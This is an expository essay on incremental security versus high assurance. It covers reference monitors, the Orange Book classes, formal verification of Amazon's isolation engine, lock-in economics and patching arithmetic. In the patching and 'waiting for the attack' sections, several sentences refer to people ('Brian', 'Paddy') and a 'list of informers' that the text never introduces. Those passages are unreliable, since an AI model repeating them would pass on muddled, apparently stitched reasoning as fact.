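# Does Incremental Security Lead to High Assurance or Lock In Inadequate Designs?

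## What incremental security and high assurance mean

Computer security is the practice of keeping people and programs from reading, changing or destroying information without authorization. Products differ in how strong an attacker they can withstand, and a vendor often has to choose between selling something this year that stops common criminals and spending years on a design that might stop a state's intelligence service, though customers may not wait for it. The incremental approach is to sell early. Each step is an improvement that customers accept now but that falls short of the security eventually wanted, and the vendor hopes later steps will make up the difference. Whether they do depends a good deal on what the first step changed inside the system.

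### Features and assurance

A security feature is something a system does, such as requiring a password or checking whether a user may open a file. Assurance is the strength of the evidence that the system enforces its security policy, the rules about who may do what. Buyers easily confuse the two because a data sheet has room for a list of features but not for the evidence.

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), usually called the Orange Book, sorted systems into graded classes, with separate requirements for features and for assurance. Systems in the top class, A1, had the same access controls and architectural features as those in the class below, B3, but their developers had to supply better evidence and control changes and delivery more strictly. Both classes required a formal model of the policy. A "convincing argument" that the design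 agreed with the model was enough at B3, while A1 developers had to write the design specification in formal terms and show the agreement by formal techniques wherever tools for that existed. Even at A1, developers needed only an informal demonstration that the code matched the specification.

Someone testing the two systems side by side would see both systems grant the same permissions and refuse the same requests. The difference would matter only when an attacker found a sequence of operations that no tester had thought of. High assurance means assurance strong enough to rely on against the most capable attackers, who look for such sequences. It usually depends on a small core that people can analyse completely.

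### The reference monitor

The idea of such a core arose because the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. Guards and locked rooms could keep outsiders away from the machine, but they couldn't stop a user with a legitimate account from writing a program to take over the operating system. James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) reported that an expert panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

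The panel set three requirements for any mechanism that implements this idea. It must mediate every access, because a check gives no protection against programs that can skip it. It must protect itself, or an attacker will alter it. And it must be small enough that the completeness of its analysis and tests can be assured, because otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two requirements.

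GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, failed all three requirements. Its hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always in force. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not have helped, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. The system also failed to protect itself, since teams of hired attackers had already broken in several times.

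*A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* (Rushby, 1984) contains an analogy that helps show why the monitor is not enough by itself. Clerks with different clearances work in separate offices and fetch folders from vaults, and a guard patrols the one hallway between them. The guard lets clerks read only from vaults at or below their own level and deposit folders only in vaults at or above it, so no secret can end up in a vault of lower classification. The protection depends on the walls as much as on the guard, because a door between two of the offices would leave the arrangement with no security even if the guard worked as well as before.

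The filing staff may also leak secrets. Suppose a filing clerk in the Unclassified vault notes which folders go out. A Secret-level clerk can spell ENIGMA by asking for the 5th, 14th, 9th, 7th, 13th and 1st smallest folders, in that order, and the filing clerk can then write the word in an unclassified file. In a computer, the filing clerk might be a file system, which nobody would list among the security features.

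A security kernel is the combination of hardware and software that implements the reference monitor. The trusted computing base includes the kernel and any other hardware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. In a careful design it is not much larger than the kernel, but in an ordinary system it may include the whole operating system.

### Why size matters

Code inside the trusted computing base often has the power to change any memory in the machine. A mistake in a device driver can therefore let an attacker rewrite the table of permissions, and every control above it will then enforce the wrong permissions. For this reason, the number of security features is a poor measure of a system's strength. Retrofits, meaning security added to a system already designed or in use, have a poor reputation for the same reason. The Department of Defense warned that when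 engineers add controls to a system that was not built around them, the trusted computing base spreads over much of the system. It is then too large to analyse, so the evidence for its security has to come from tests, which cannot be exhaustive.

The Linux kernel runs on most of the world's servers and phones. In September 2026 TechSpot put its source at around 40 million lines. Releases 6.9 to 6.19 averaged about 500 catalogued vulnerabilities each, but release 7.2 passed 1,500 because AI tools had begun to scan the code. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) reported that the kernel's maintainers published 432 vulnerabilities in two days in July. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that by November a single OpenAI model had found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the kernel.

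These counts overstate the danger. Most entries are low priority or concern obsolete drivers, and the catalogue's definition is so broad that almost any bug fix with some bearing on security can get an entry. The counts still matter for assurance, because the Linux kernel had these flaws even though it had access controls all along. Each repair removes one flaw but leaves the number remaining unknown. Rushby made this point long ago about penetration testing, which can reveal flaws but cannot show their absence. AI systems may one day be able to search a code base of this size exhaustively, but a count that rises with each release does not suggest that they are close.

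### What a proof covers

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program or design meets its specification. The proof covers all inputs, whereas a test tries only some. A recent example is the Nitro Isolation Engine, which Amazon's cloud business put into general service in June 2026. Amazon rents out virtual machines, many of which share one physical server, and software called a hypervisor keeps them apart. The engine is a small component of that hypervisor whose only job is this separation. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains how the proof works.

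The engineers write a contract for each operation that states what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. They then work backwards through the code to find the least demanding starting condition that ensures the result the contract specifies. For the expression *x* + *y*, the condition is that the sum fits in the space available for it. Finally, they prove that the contract's starting condition guarantees the condition they found, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step of the proof.

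Confidentiality needs a different kind of statement, one that compares two machine states. Suppose two machines hold the same number in a public register and different numbers in a private one. An observer who sees only the public registers cannot tell the machines apart. If a program then sets the public register to 1 depending on what the private register holds, the observer can tell them apart and has learned something secret. The engineers had to prove that states that look alike to an observer before any verified operation also look alike after it. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, adds that the theorem makes an exception for information that the policy permits to leave a virtual machine.

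The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and 330,000 six months later, comparable in scale to seL4, an earlier verified operating-system kernel. Saidi states in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof covers the operations for starting, running and tearing down a virtual machine, and that it assumes a correct compiler and correct hardware. The proof therefore does not rule out attacks that exploit a fault in the processor.

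The specification can also be the weak point. Bell and LaPadula's model, the best-known security model of the 1970s, came with a "Basic Security Theorem" that many people took as a mark of its quality. McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* showed that the same theorem can be proved for obviously insecure models. The value of a proof therefore depends on what it states. It also depends on the threat model, which defines which attackers and attacks a design should resist and which it leaves out.

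Cost has long been the main practical objection to high assurance, and that cost is changing. For example, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (2026) reports on using AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system.

### Adding, isolating, replacing

Some security work on an existing product adds a feature, such as an audit log or a second password. This leaves the trusted computing base the same size or makes it slightly larger. The feature may be well worth having, but it adds no evidence that everything beneath it is secure.

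Isolating an old part means keeping the old code in service but removing its ability to do harm. Amazon did this with its hypervisor, introduced in 2017, which kept customers apart but also contained device drivers and business logic and had not been designed for verification. The engineers moved the enforcement of isolation into the new engine, which sits underneath. The old hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created and when they run, but the engine now checks and performs any operation that touches a customer's data. The idea descends from *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981), which proposed treating a secure system as a set of separate machines joined by a few trusted functions. Customers kept the same feature, isolation, with much stronger evidence behind it, as in the step from B3 to A1, but here the evidence required a new core.

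Replacing the architecture is the most extensive change. Architecture here means how a system is divided into parts and which parts must be trusted, both of which are hard to change later. Other programs depend on how the parts fit together, so their owners may have to change those programs too.

### Built in or bolted on

Much of this vocabulary comes from people who believed security has to be built in from the start. James Anderson's panel saw little chance of securing a system by retrofitting it, and estimated, in 1972 dollars, what each approach would cost the owner and the attacker.

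| Course | Cost to the owner, per system | Cost to penetrate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system as it is | nothing | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrite selected parts | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesign and rewrite | $10 million | blocked |

On these figures, half a million dollars of repairs raised the attacker's cost by $5,000. The panel had in mind a real case in which a user and a manufacturer responded to a successful break-in by spending 10 to 15 person-years on more than 250 changes to an operating system. A second team then broke in again with less than a week's work. The "blocked" in the last row deserves less weight because it was a forecast about a system that did not yet exist.

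Irvine, in *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education*, added that vendors' fixes in those years usually introduced new flaws. Irvine said such systems persisted because customers did not know better and managers would not pay for what the market did not demand.

Hardly anyone in the industry defends bolted-on security by name. The case for it is economic, and *Bolt-On vs Baked-In Cybersecurity* (Lin, 2022) presents it fairly before criticising it. Security work adds nothing to what a new product can do, and being early often decides who wins a market. A manager who expects few serious flaws to surface may sensibly wait and pay to fix them when they do. But if the product succeeds, a late repair can reopen decisions made early in the design, and its cost grows with the number of users.

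Ross Anderson, in *The Initial Costs and Maintenance Costs of Protocols*, goes further in defence of patching. Software has become so complex that the only way to build version *N* is to start from version *N* − 1, so a method that perfects the first version and neglects maintenance solves the wrong problem. If an attacker can compromise only a small share of a network at a time, spending on recovery may do more good than spending on initial security, and it can be rational to ship an insecure system and patch it later. This argument works for losses that a defender can absorb, but it is weaker for stolen secrets, which a patch can't recover. Anderson notes that patching also has limits, since a change to a bank-card payment protocol can involve 20,000 financial institutions and dozens of software vendors.

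Building security in does not guarantee a secure product either. Lin observes that senior management usually gives designers a product's functions as fixed requirements, including functions that make the product harder to secure. The designers do the best they can within those limits, and the company calls the result secure by design. Lin's test is to ask a vendor to name one function it gave up for security.

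The two camps are closer in practice than in their stated positions. The 1972 panel scorned patching, but it also estimated $4.9 million for interim work on existing systems, alongside $8 million for its secure prototype. One proposal was a database that people could query but not program, which gives a malicious user far fewer means of attack. The panel wanted the model of a secure system first, so that the interim work could draw on it. Amazon's engine can be classed either way, because it retrofits a hypervisor with a new core that has security built in.

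It is therefore more useful to ask two questions about each case. The first is how much of the step the builders of the high-assurance version could reuse. The reuse share is the fraction of the work needed for high assurance that was already done in an earlier step. At Amazon, the old hypervisor continued to create and schedule virtual machines, while the isolation core and its proofs were new. The second question is whether the step made the next one harder. A step that sells well brings in users, equipment and habits that somebody must later move. If moving them takes too much money or effort, users stay with the inadequate design even when a better one is available, which economists call lock-in.

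## How early technical choices become hard to reverse

Economists have studied lock-in mainly through typewriters, video recorders and power stations. Their central idea is path dependence, meaning that an outcome depends on the order of earlier choices as well as the merits of the options. If two products are about equally good, the one that happens to sell better in its first year may take the whole market and keep it after a better product appears.

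### How a lead becomes permanent

W. Brian Arthur, an economist at Stanford, built the best-known model of this process. The research institute IIASA issued the first version of his paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, in 1983. By IIASA's count, Arthur rewrote it 14 times before a journal published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* in 1989.

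The model has many buyers, whose old equipment wears out at different times. Each buyer must then choose one of two new technologies, A or B, and keep it. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because its makers learn from experience and sell later buyers an improved version.

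Take a buyer who prefers B. Let *b* be what B would be worth to this buyer if nobody had adopted it yet, *a* what A would be worth, and *s* the value that each existing user adds. If *nA* people have already chosen A and *nB* have chosen B, then A is now worth *a* + *s·nA* to the buyer and B is worth *b* + *s·nB*. The buyer will choose A, despite preferring B, when

*a* + *s·nA* > *b* + *s·nB*, or equivalently *nA* − *nB* > (*b* − *a*)/*s*.

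With *b* = 10, *a* = 8 and *s* = 0.1, the right-hand side is 2/0.1 = 20. Once A leads by more than 20 users, buyers of both kinds choose A. Each purchase then increases A's lead, so no one buys B again.

Until that happens, each purchase is equally likely to raise A's lead by one or lower it by one, depending on which technology the buyer prefers. If A's supporters are just as loyal, they will switch when B leads by more than 20, so each technology has an even chance of winning. One of them wins after an average of 441 purchases (21 × 21). If A's supporters are less loyal and will switch when B leads by more than 10, A's chance falls to about one in three.

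The average wait also depends on how much each user adds. If *s* is 0.2 instead of 0.1, a lead of more than 10 for either side locks in the market, which happens after 121 purchases on average. The economist Robin Cowan found the same pattern in simulations for the thesis *Backing the Wrong Horse*. With stronger learning effects, markets locked in sooner and were more likely to lock in to the inferior technology. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to sell a simple product first and learn from its users, because the learning that improves the product also leaves a rival design less time to win.

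Each buyer in Arthur's model chooses the better option at the time, but the result can still be poor for buyers as a group, and small subsidies can correct it only early on. In the example above, a buyer who prefers B would need a subsidy of just over 3 to choose it when A leads by 50 users, and of just over 18 when A leads by 200.

In the model, not every market locks in to one technology. If adoption makes a technology more expensive, as when hydroelectric companies run out of good dam sites, competing technologies share the market. They can also share it if the gains from learning level off before either technology has a large enough lead.

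Arthur also thought the most common real case was simpler than the model. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and the conditions then change. By then, users and makers of compatible equipment have adapted to it, and a better alternative can't get started. Arthur's examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. Many computer systems have a similar history. Their designers expected a few trusted users in one building, but strangers later gained access over a network.

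### The installed base

The buyers in Arthur's model look only at what others have already chosen. Real buyers also have to guess what others will choose next, a problem Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied in two 1980s papers. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) deals with firms that could all move to a new standard. If the firms know one another's preferences and all prefer the new standard, they all move. If they are unsure of one another's preferences, each may wait for another to go first, and they may all stay with the old standard even though every firm would rather switch. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia.

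*Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) considers how adoption unfolds over time, as new users arrive while earlier users stay with what they have. The installed base is the equipment, software and habits already in use, which a new design must work with or replace. The first people to adopt a new technology have few others to exchange files or messages with until more follow, so they may reasonably choose the old one instead. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives a railway example: a track gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting lines use the same gauge. This problem can be severe for network security protocols, because an early adopter may get little protection until others join.

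Farrell and Saloner also found the opposite error, in which new users rush to the new technology and ignore the loss to existing users, whose network stops growing. Staying with an old design can therefore be the right outcome. For users, the burden of a forced migration to a more secure system can outweigh the benefit of the security.

An installed base can also grow up around one early customer with unusual needs. The US Navy wanted reactors for submarines. The light-water type, which uses ordinary water as its coolant, suited them, and the Navy adopted it and developed it heavily. When a market for civilian power emerged, light water had a long head start because engineers already knew how to build it, and it was entrenched before the competing designs were ready. Today it dominates the world market, although Cowan cites mounting evidence that it is an inferior technology. It is easier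 to establish how light water became entrenched than how much was lost as a result, because no rival received the same investment and nobody knows how good the others would have become with it.

### Was a better option available?

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in 1873 so that the bars of an early typewriter would jam less often. Employers bought the machines, schools taught the layout, typists learned it, and other manufacturers copied it. In 1932 August Dvorak invented a layout that supporters reported was 35% faster, but it never caught on.

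Paul David made this story central to the subject in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He argued that three conditions together locked the industry into QWERTY. The parts of the system depended on one another, since a typist's training was useful only on a matching machine. The cost of using a layout fell as more people used it. And the investment was hard to undo, because retraining typists was expensive. David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on the wrong system, and repeated a claim that a typist would recover the cost of learning Dvorak within ten days.

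Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They traced much of the Dvorak keyboard's reputation to a badly designed wartime US Navy test, in which Dvorak himself may have been involved. They also pointed to a 1956 government test in which typists retrained on Dvorak did no better than QWERTY typists who received extra practice. If they are right, people kept QWERTY because switching wasn't worth the trouble.

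Their broader objection is that people use "path dependence" for three different claims. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), separated them as follows:

- **First degree.** An early choice has lasting effects, but there is nothing wrong with the result. A factory keeps its power system for decades, and the owner knew this when buying it.
- **Second degree.** The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. People regret it, and it is expensive to change.
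- **Third degree.** The choice was an avoidable error. Somebody knew of a better option, or knows of one now, and the benefits of taking it exceed all the costs, including the cost of organising the switch.

They considered only the last a market failure, and argued that writers often establish one of the weaker claims and then draw the stronger conclusion. The distinction is useful for security because the flaws in an old system and the expense of replacing it do not alone show that its builders should have done anything differently. A critic has to name a design the builders could have chosen, show that they had reason to know of it, and account for the cost of moving to it.

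Liebowitz and Margolis also doubted that avoidable errors last long, since anyone who knows of a better option can make money by getting others to switch to it. They discussed an example of Arthur's in which the first buyer gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, but B improves faster and becomes the better choice once more than 30 people have adopted it. Arthur's buyers all choose A, but if B has an owner, the owner can pay early buyers to choose B and recover the money from later ones, much as a landowner might offer low rents to the first firms in a new business district.

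Their main historical case is the contest between the Betamax and VHS home video formats. Sony's Betamax had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years before VHS machines went on sale there in 1977. That head start could have locked buyers and manufacturers in to Betamax, but VHS was outselling it within months, and by more than two to one by the middle of 1979. The VHS cassette was larger and held more tape, and at the American launch its machines could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax. Betamax's installed base didn't protect it from a rival that was better in a way customers cared about.

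This is good evidence against treating every early lead as decisive. But the escape from lock-in that Liebowitz and Margolis describe requires that buyers can recognise the better product and that somebody can profit by promoting it. Anyone can see whether a tape is long enough for a football match, but few buyers can tell whether a design would withstand attack by an intelligence service. Many security standards also have no owner who could subsidise the first adopters.

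### Why sellers ship first and add security later

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Ross Anderson, 2001) applies George Akerlof's theory of the used-car market to security products, whose quality buyers can't judge. Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. The sellers know which are which but the buyers don't, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, and when buyers notice that only bad cars are on offer, the price falls to $1,000. A vendor who has paid for years of careful design is in the same position as the owner of a good car, because the competing product has the same list of features and costs less.

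Independent evaluation is the obvious remedy, but how well it works depends on who pays the evaluator. Under the Orange Book, the US government evaluated products for its own use. Later schemes, including the international Common Criteria, let vendors choose and pay a commercial laboratory. Anderson argued that this encouraged vendors to seek the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions. He reported that the Common Criteria approach had not worked satisfactorily in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had been involved in.

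Even a vendor whose customers could judge security might put it off. Software is expensive to write and almost free to copy, its value often grows with the number of users, and switching to another product is costly. These conditions favour a single dominant firm, so entering a market quickly is extremely important. Anderson therefore called it "perfectly rational" in many such markets to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", an approach people called the Microsoft philosophy.

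Such a strategy affects a product's architecture as well as its release date. An operating system needs application programs, and strict security makes them harder to write. A company trying to establish an operating system therefore has good reason to leave the restrictions out or make them easy to bypass. Windows NT had access controls, but Anderson observed that they were often irrelevant because most applications either ran with an administrator's powers or needed dangerously powerful system services. Once thousands of programs depend on those powers, the vendor can't remove them without breaking the programs. For the same reason, Anderson did not expect a minimal trusted computing base to reach the mass market soon.

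Microsoft did eventually deliver the promised later version. Anderson's chapter *Economics* (2020) recounts that security problems annoyed customers so much that Bill Gates halted development until all the engineers had taken a secure coding course. The company then invested in better testing, code analysis and regular patches, and exploitable vulnerabilities became fewer and shorter-lived in later releases. Security thus improved incrementally, but attackers improved too, and some of the added protection was meant to benefit other companies. Anderson cites the researcher Peter Gutmann's observation that much more effort went into protecting premium video than into protecting users' credit card numbers.

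Web payments turned out less well. In the mid-1990s, Microsoft and Netscape were competing for the browser market, and both adopted SSL, the encryption protocol that later became TLS. It left users to decide whether to trust a website's certificate, a digital document used to verify the site's identity. A competing protocol called SET would have required banks to issue a certificate to every online customer, which was too expensive. SSL was cheap and quick to deploy, and it encrypted card numbers in transit, but it left users open to phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted site. Anderson adds that most of the parties now try to shift liability for fraud onto one another, and that this blocks progress towards a better system.

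A vendor may profit when its customers find it expensive to leave. Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian showed that the value of a software company equals the total cost its customers would face in switching to a competitor. In Anderson's example, a firm has paid $150 a copy for Microsoft Office for each of its 100 staff, or $15,000 in total. If the firm could install a free alternative, convert its files and retrain everyone for less than that, it would leave. If switching cost more, Microsoft could raise the price. A vendor therefore has a financial reason to make switching expensive, which works against customers who plan to move to a more secure design later.

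### How far patching can go

A vendor that ships early expects to fix flaws as people find them. Anderson used simple arithmetic to show how hard it is to reach high assurance this way. In the example, a large product has a million bugs, and a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug in that time, while a defender has 10 million hours a year. Anderson wrote that the defender would find 100,000 bugs, a tenth of the total, but on these assumptions the number is nearer 10,000. The chance that the defender has already found the attacker's bug is therefore about 1%, even though the defender has done 10,000 times as much testing.

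Brian would need about 3 billion hours of testing, or 300 years at this rate, to have a 95% chance of finding any given bug. Automated bug-finding of the kind OpenAI has applied to the Linux kernel may supply that much effort, but attackers can use it too. Anderson mentioned other ways the defender's odds could improve. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, in which case Paddy needs 100 helpers. A new compiler might remove a whole class of bugs. Or the designers could make the security-critical part small enough for people to find all its bugs, which is the argument for a security kernel.

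Eric Rescorla concluded that removing one bug hardly affects an attacker's chance of finding another. His conclusion depends heavily on the assumption, which he thought roughly true, that bugs are independent and equally hard to find. In 2006, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found that the rate of new vulnerability reports in the core of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasise security, had fallen over six years. Patching can therefore improve a code base, at least when its maintainers care about security and limit what they add. But a determined attacker needs only one flaw and may still find it among those that remain.

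### Waiting for the attack

*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2009) gives a formal argument for delaying some security spending. In its model, a defender has many possible weak points and can pay to close any of them. In each round, the attacker exploits the cheapest one, as long as the attack is profitable, but the defender doesn't know for certain which one that is. Closing them all in advance would waste money on weak points that would never be attacked. The defender can instead wait for an attack to reveal the weakest point and then close it, which makes the next attack more expensive, until attacking is no longer profitable. It can therefore be rational to spend little at first and more later, even when good defences are already available. How much to spend in advance depends on how much the defender knows about coming attacks and how much of the earlier spending still counts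 when the defences need an upgrade.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that a company has ten weak points, that each costs 3 to close, and that criminals will use two of them. Closing all ten costs 30. If the company instead waits and closes only the two that are attacked, and each attack costs it 5, the total is 2 × (5 + 3) = 16. Waiting is cheaper as long as each attack costs less than 12.

The model suits the cases that Böhme and Moore examined, payment cards and computers that criminals hijack for online crime, where losses are frequent and mostly small. Attackers repeat whatever works, so defenders soon discover it. The model is a poor guide when a single theft does most of the damage. If each attack in the example costs 50, waiting costs 106 and closing everything costs 30. The list of informers is an extreme case, since the army gains little from learning afterwards which flaw Paddy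 used.

Waiting also fails if the defender never notices the attack. Spies can copy a file and leave the original in place, whereas stolen money shows up as a loss in somebody's accounts. According to Anderson's later chapter, an intelligence agency may be the first to use a vulnerability, covertly, before anyone who would report it finds it. A defender who sees no attacks might then conclude that the weak point doesn't matter.

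Böhme and Moore's model also assumes that the defender can close a gap before the next round. A company can do that with a patch or a new fraud rule, but a new architecture takes years to build. If a response takes five years, the defender has to start it well before an attack provides evidence that it is needed.

### When a step is worth taking

A simple rule can combine these considerations. It is an illustration that does not come from any of the works above, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that an organisation can either take an incremental step now or wait. The step costs *I* and gives interim protection worth *B* (unrelated to Arthur's technology B). With probability *p*, the organisation will later need high assurance, which would cost *D* to build from nothing. The discount factor *δ* converts later costs into present ones.

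If the organisation waits, its expected later cost is *δpD*. If it takes the step, and the reuse share is *ρ*, the remaining work costs (1 − *ρ*)*D*. However, the step may also add *ΔM* to the cost of migrating users, data and dependent programs. Subtracting one course from the other gives the rule. The step is better than waiting if

*B* − *I* + *δp*(*ρD* − *ΔM*) > 0.

Let *B* = 15, *I* = 20, *δ* = 0.8, *p* = 0.5 and *D* = 100. The table compares a step that later engineers can mostly build on with one they will have to remove.

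| | Reusable step | Dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse share, *ρ* | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Added migration cost, *ΔM* | 5 | 40 |
| Protection now minus cost, *B* − *I* | −5 | −5 |
| Effect on later costs, *δp*(*ρD* − *ΔM*) | +10 | −14 |
| Total | +5 | −19 |

Both steps cost the same and provide equal interim protection, but that protection alone is worth less than the cost. They differ only in how they affect the later project. With an added migration cost of 5, a step is worth taking if its reuse share is above 17.5%. Even the dead end would be worth taking if its interim protection were worth more than 34. An organisation under attack today may value protection that highly, in which case a stopgap can be the right choice even though someone will have to remove it later.

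The rule so far leaves out any effect a step may have on whether the organisation ever gets high assurance. A step can help by training engineers and creating customers for a stronger product, or hurt by leading managers to believe they have dealt with the problem. Let *Δq* be the step's effect on the chance that high assurance is ready when the organisation needs it, and *L* the loss if it is not. The rule then gains the term *δpΔqL*. If the reusable step lowers that chance by five percentage points and the loss would be 500, the term is 0.8 × 0.5 × (−0.05) × 500 = −10, which reduces the step's score from +5 to −5.

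A fall of 2.5 percentage points in probability would cancel the advantage of the reusable step, because the possible loss is so much larger than the other quantities. Nobody can estimate *Δq* that precisely for a real product, so the rule can't settle close cases. But it does show that engineers can't justify a step on reuse alone when a failure would be catastrophic.

A step can therefore lock in a design in two ways. It can make migration harder, as each new QWERTY user did and as each program written to need administrator rights does. Or it can weaken demand for the next step without making that step technically harder. The second effect is harder to notice because nothing in the system gets worse. The common attacks stop, and the buyer, who could never judge the design, sees less reason to pay for a better one. Anderson's chapter opens with a remark by Earl Boebert, a veteran designer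 of secure systems, that society increasingly needs high-assurance software and that market forces will never provide it.

The result also depends on whose costs are counted. A vendor counts the sales from an early product, but its customers pay most of the migration cost and may bear most of the loss from a breach. Anderson's 2001 paper gives cash machines as an example. If a customer disputed a withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security and had much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

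## The Orange Book's graded security classes

In the 1980s, the US government began to evaluate commercial computer products and assign them to the Orange Book's security classes, so that buyers who couldn't judge a product's design could go by its class. Vendors were expected to enter near the bottom and work upwards. The evaluations, which ran from 1984 to 1998, are therefore an early test of whether modest steps lead to high assurance.

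### From building systems to grading them

For most of the 1970s the Department of Defense paid for its own secure systems. James Anderson's panel had assumed normal military procurement, in which research produces a specification, the government invites bids and suppliers build to order. By the late 1970s the department's research agency, ARPA, was helping to fund at least four secure operating systems, all at organisations that did contract research for the government. Lipner points out in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that researchers had not yet addressed how to get such work into commercial products.

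Steve Walker, who had run ARPA's security research and moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978, changed the plan so that vendors would put security into their ordinary products and the government would judge them against published criteria. What first persuaded him is unclear. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that he wanted companies to sell secure systems to anyone, and that he rejected the National Security Agency (NSA) practice of vetting an encryption supplier's staff and dictating the equipment's design. The department also had a practical reason for the change, because its special-purpose computers became harder to maintain as manufacturers dropped the hardware and the people who understood the software moved to other jobs.

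Vendors preferred the new policy. An evaluation might limit what they could sell to the government, but it would not require them to build a security kernel to someone else's specification. Evaluations were free, and vendors could advertise their place on the government's Evaluated Products List. Walker proposed putting the evaluators in the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian body, but the NSA's director refused to accept this. The department's Computer Security Center opened inside the NSA in 1981.

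### What each class adds

The lower classes rely on discretionary controls, under which the owner of a file decides who else may read it. Systems rated B1 or higher must also have mandatory controls, which attach a classification to each file and a clearance to each user, and enforce rules that ordinary users can't waive. These rules, the same ones the guard enforces in Rushby's hallway, forbid users to read anything above their own level or write anything below it. The ban on writing down guards against Trojan horses, programs that do something useful while secretly doing something else. For example, a user with a Secret clearance might run a text editor that quietly copies Secret files into an unclassified one. The user may read those files, so a rule about reading would not stop the copying.

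The middle column below condenses the official summaries reprinted in the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991). The examples come from a May 1982 draft quoted in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a memoir by Schaefer, the Center's chief scientist.

| Class | What it adds | Example in the 1982 draft |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing: the product failed its evaluation | None |
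| C1 | Separation of users, who can restrict access to their files | Unix |
| C2 | Individual accountability through logins and an audit log | Security packages for IBM's MVS operating system |
| B1 | Labels on data, and mandatory controls over a defined set of users and files | GCOS with security added |
| B2 | Mandatory controls over everything, a formal policy model, a trusted computing base divided into critical and non-critical parts, and attention to covert channels | The commercial version of Multics, a time-sharing system |
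| B3 | A trusted computing base that meets the reference monitor requirements and leaves out code the policy does not need | A redesign of Multics, cancelled in 1976 |
| A1 | No new functions, but a formally specified and verified design | Honeywell's SCOMP and three other government-funded systems |

A covert channel passes information through something that wasn't meant to carry it. MacKenzie and Pottinger give the example of an unclassified file that two programs can open, one running at Top Secret and the other with no clearance. The operating system won't let a program change a file while another program is reading it. The Top Secret program can send a 1 by reading the file and a 0 by leaving it alone, and the other program receives each bit by checking whether it can write to the file. This breaks no mandatory rules, because nothing Top Secret has been written anywhere. To find such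 channels, an analyst has to examine every resource that programs share.

### Where the steps change character

A vendor could reach C2 without changing the structure of its operating system. IBM's customers, for example, could buy a security package and install it on top of MVS. B1 required more work of the same kind. The draft's example of a B1 candidate was a version of GCOS with labels, which would still have failed all three reference monitor requirements, as GCOS had in 1972.

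Vendors could not meet B2 this way. They had to separate the trusted code that enforced the policy from the trusted code that merely ran alongside it, and show that the mandatory rules covered every program and file. At B3 they had to move the non-essential code out of the trusted code. The draft avoided the term "security kernel", which was controversial, but Schaefer says the drafters meant B3 to require one. For a system like GCOS, this amounted to a new architecture.

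The class names obscured how much harder some steps were than others. The lowest class in each division was meant to be within reach of a good product at the top of the division below, so B1 was essentially C2 with labels and A1 was B3 with a verified design. The two hardest steps, from B1 to B2 and from B2 to B3, were therefore both within division B. Roger Schell, the Center's deputy director, had also worked from the top down, starting with what it would take to resist a determined adversary and removing requirements until the lowest classes resembled products already on sale. That method gives a sound ranking of finished systems, but it doesn't show that a vendor can build them in the same order.

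Some critics at the time opposed graded classes and proposed that each developer choose a suitable set of functions and assurances for its product. Schell successfully argued that procurement officers, who knew how to specify a purchase but not how to compare designs, needed a short ordered list of classes.

### The plan to climb

The low classes were a concession to products already in use. A 1979 proposal by Grace Nibaldi of MITRE, a government-funded research organisation, had required extensive mandatory controls at every evaluated level except the lowest. The 1982 draft allowed two classes without them, C1 and C2, because most commercial products had no such controls. According to Lipner, the Center thought that vendors would have their existing products evaluated at C2, add labels to reach B1, and meanwhile start the "real work" on B2 and above. Staff called B1 "mandatory access control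 training wheels". Many vendors believed in this progression too, and their conference papers from the 1980s suggest that they were doing development work for the higher classes.

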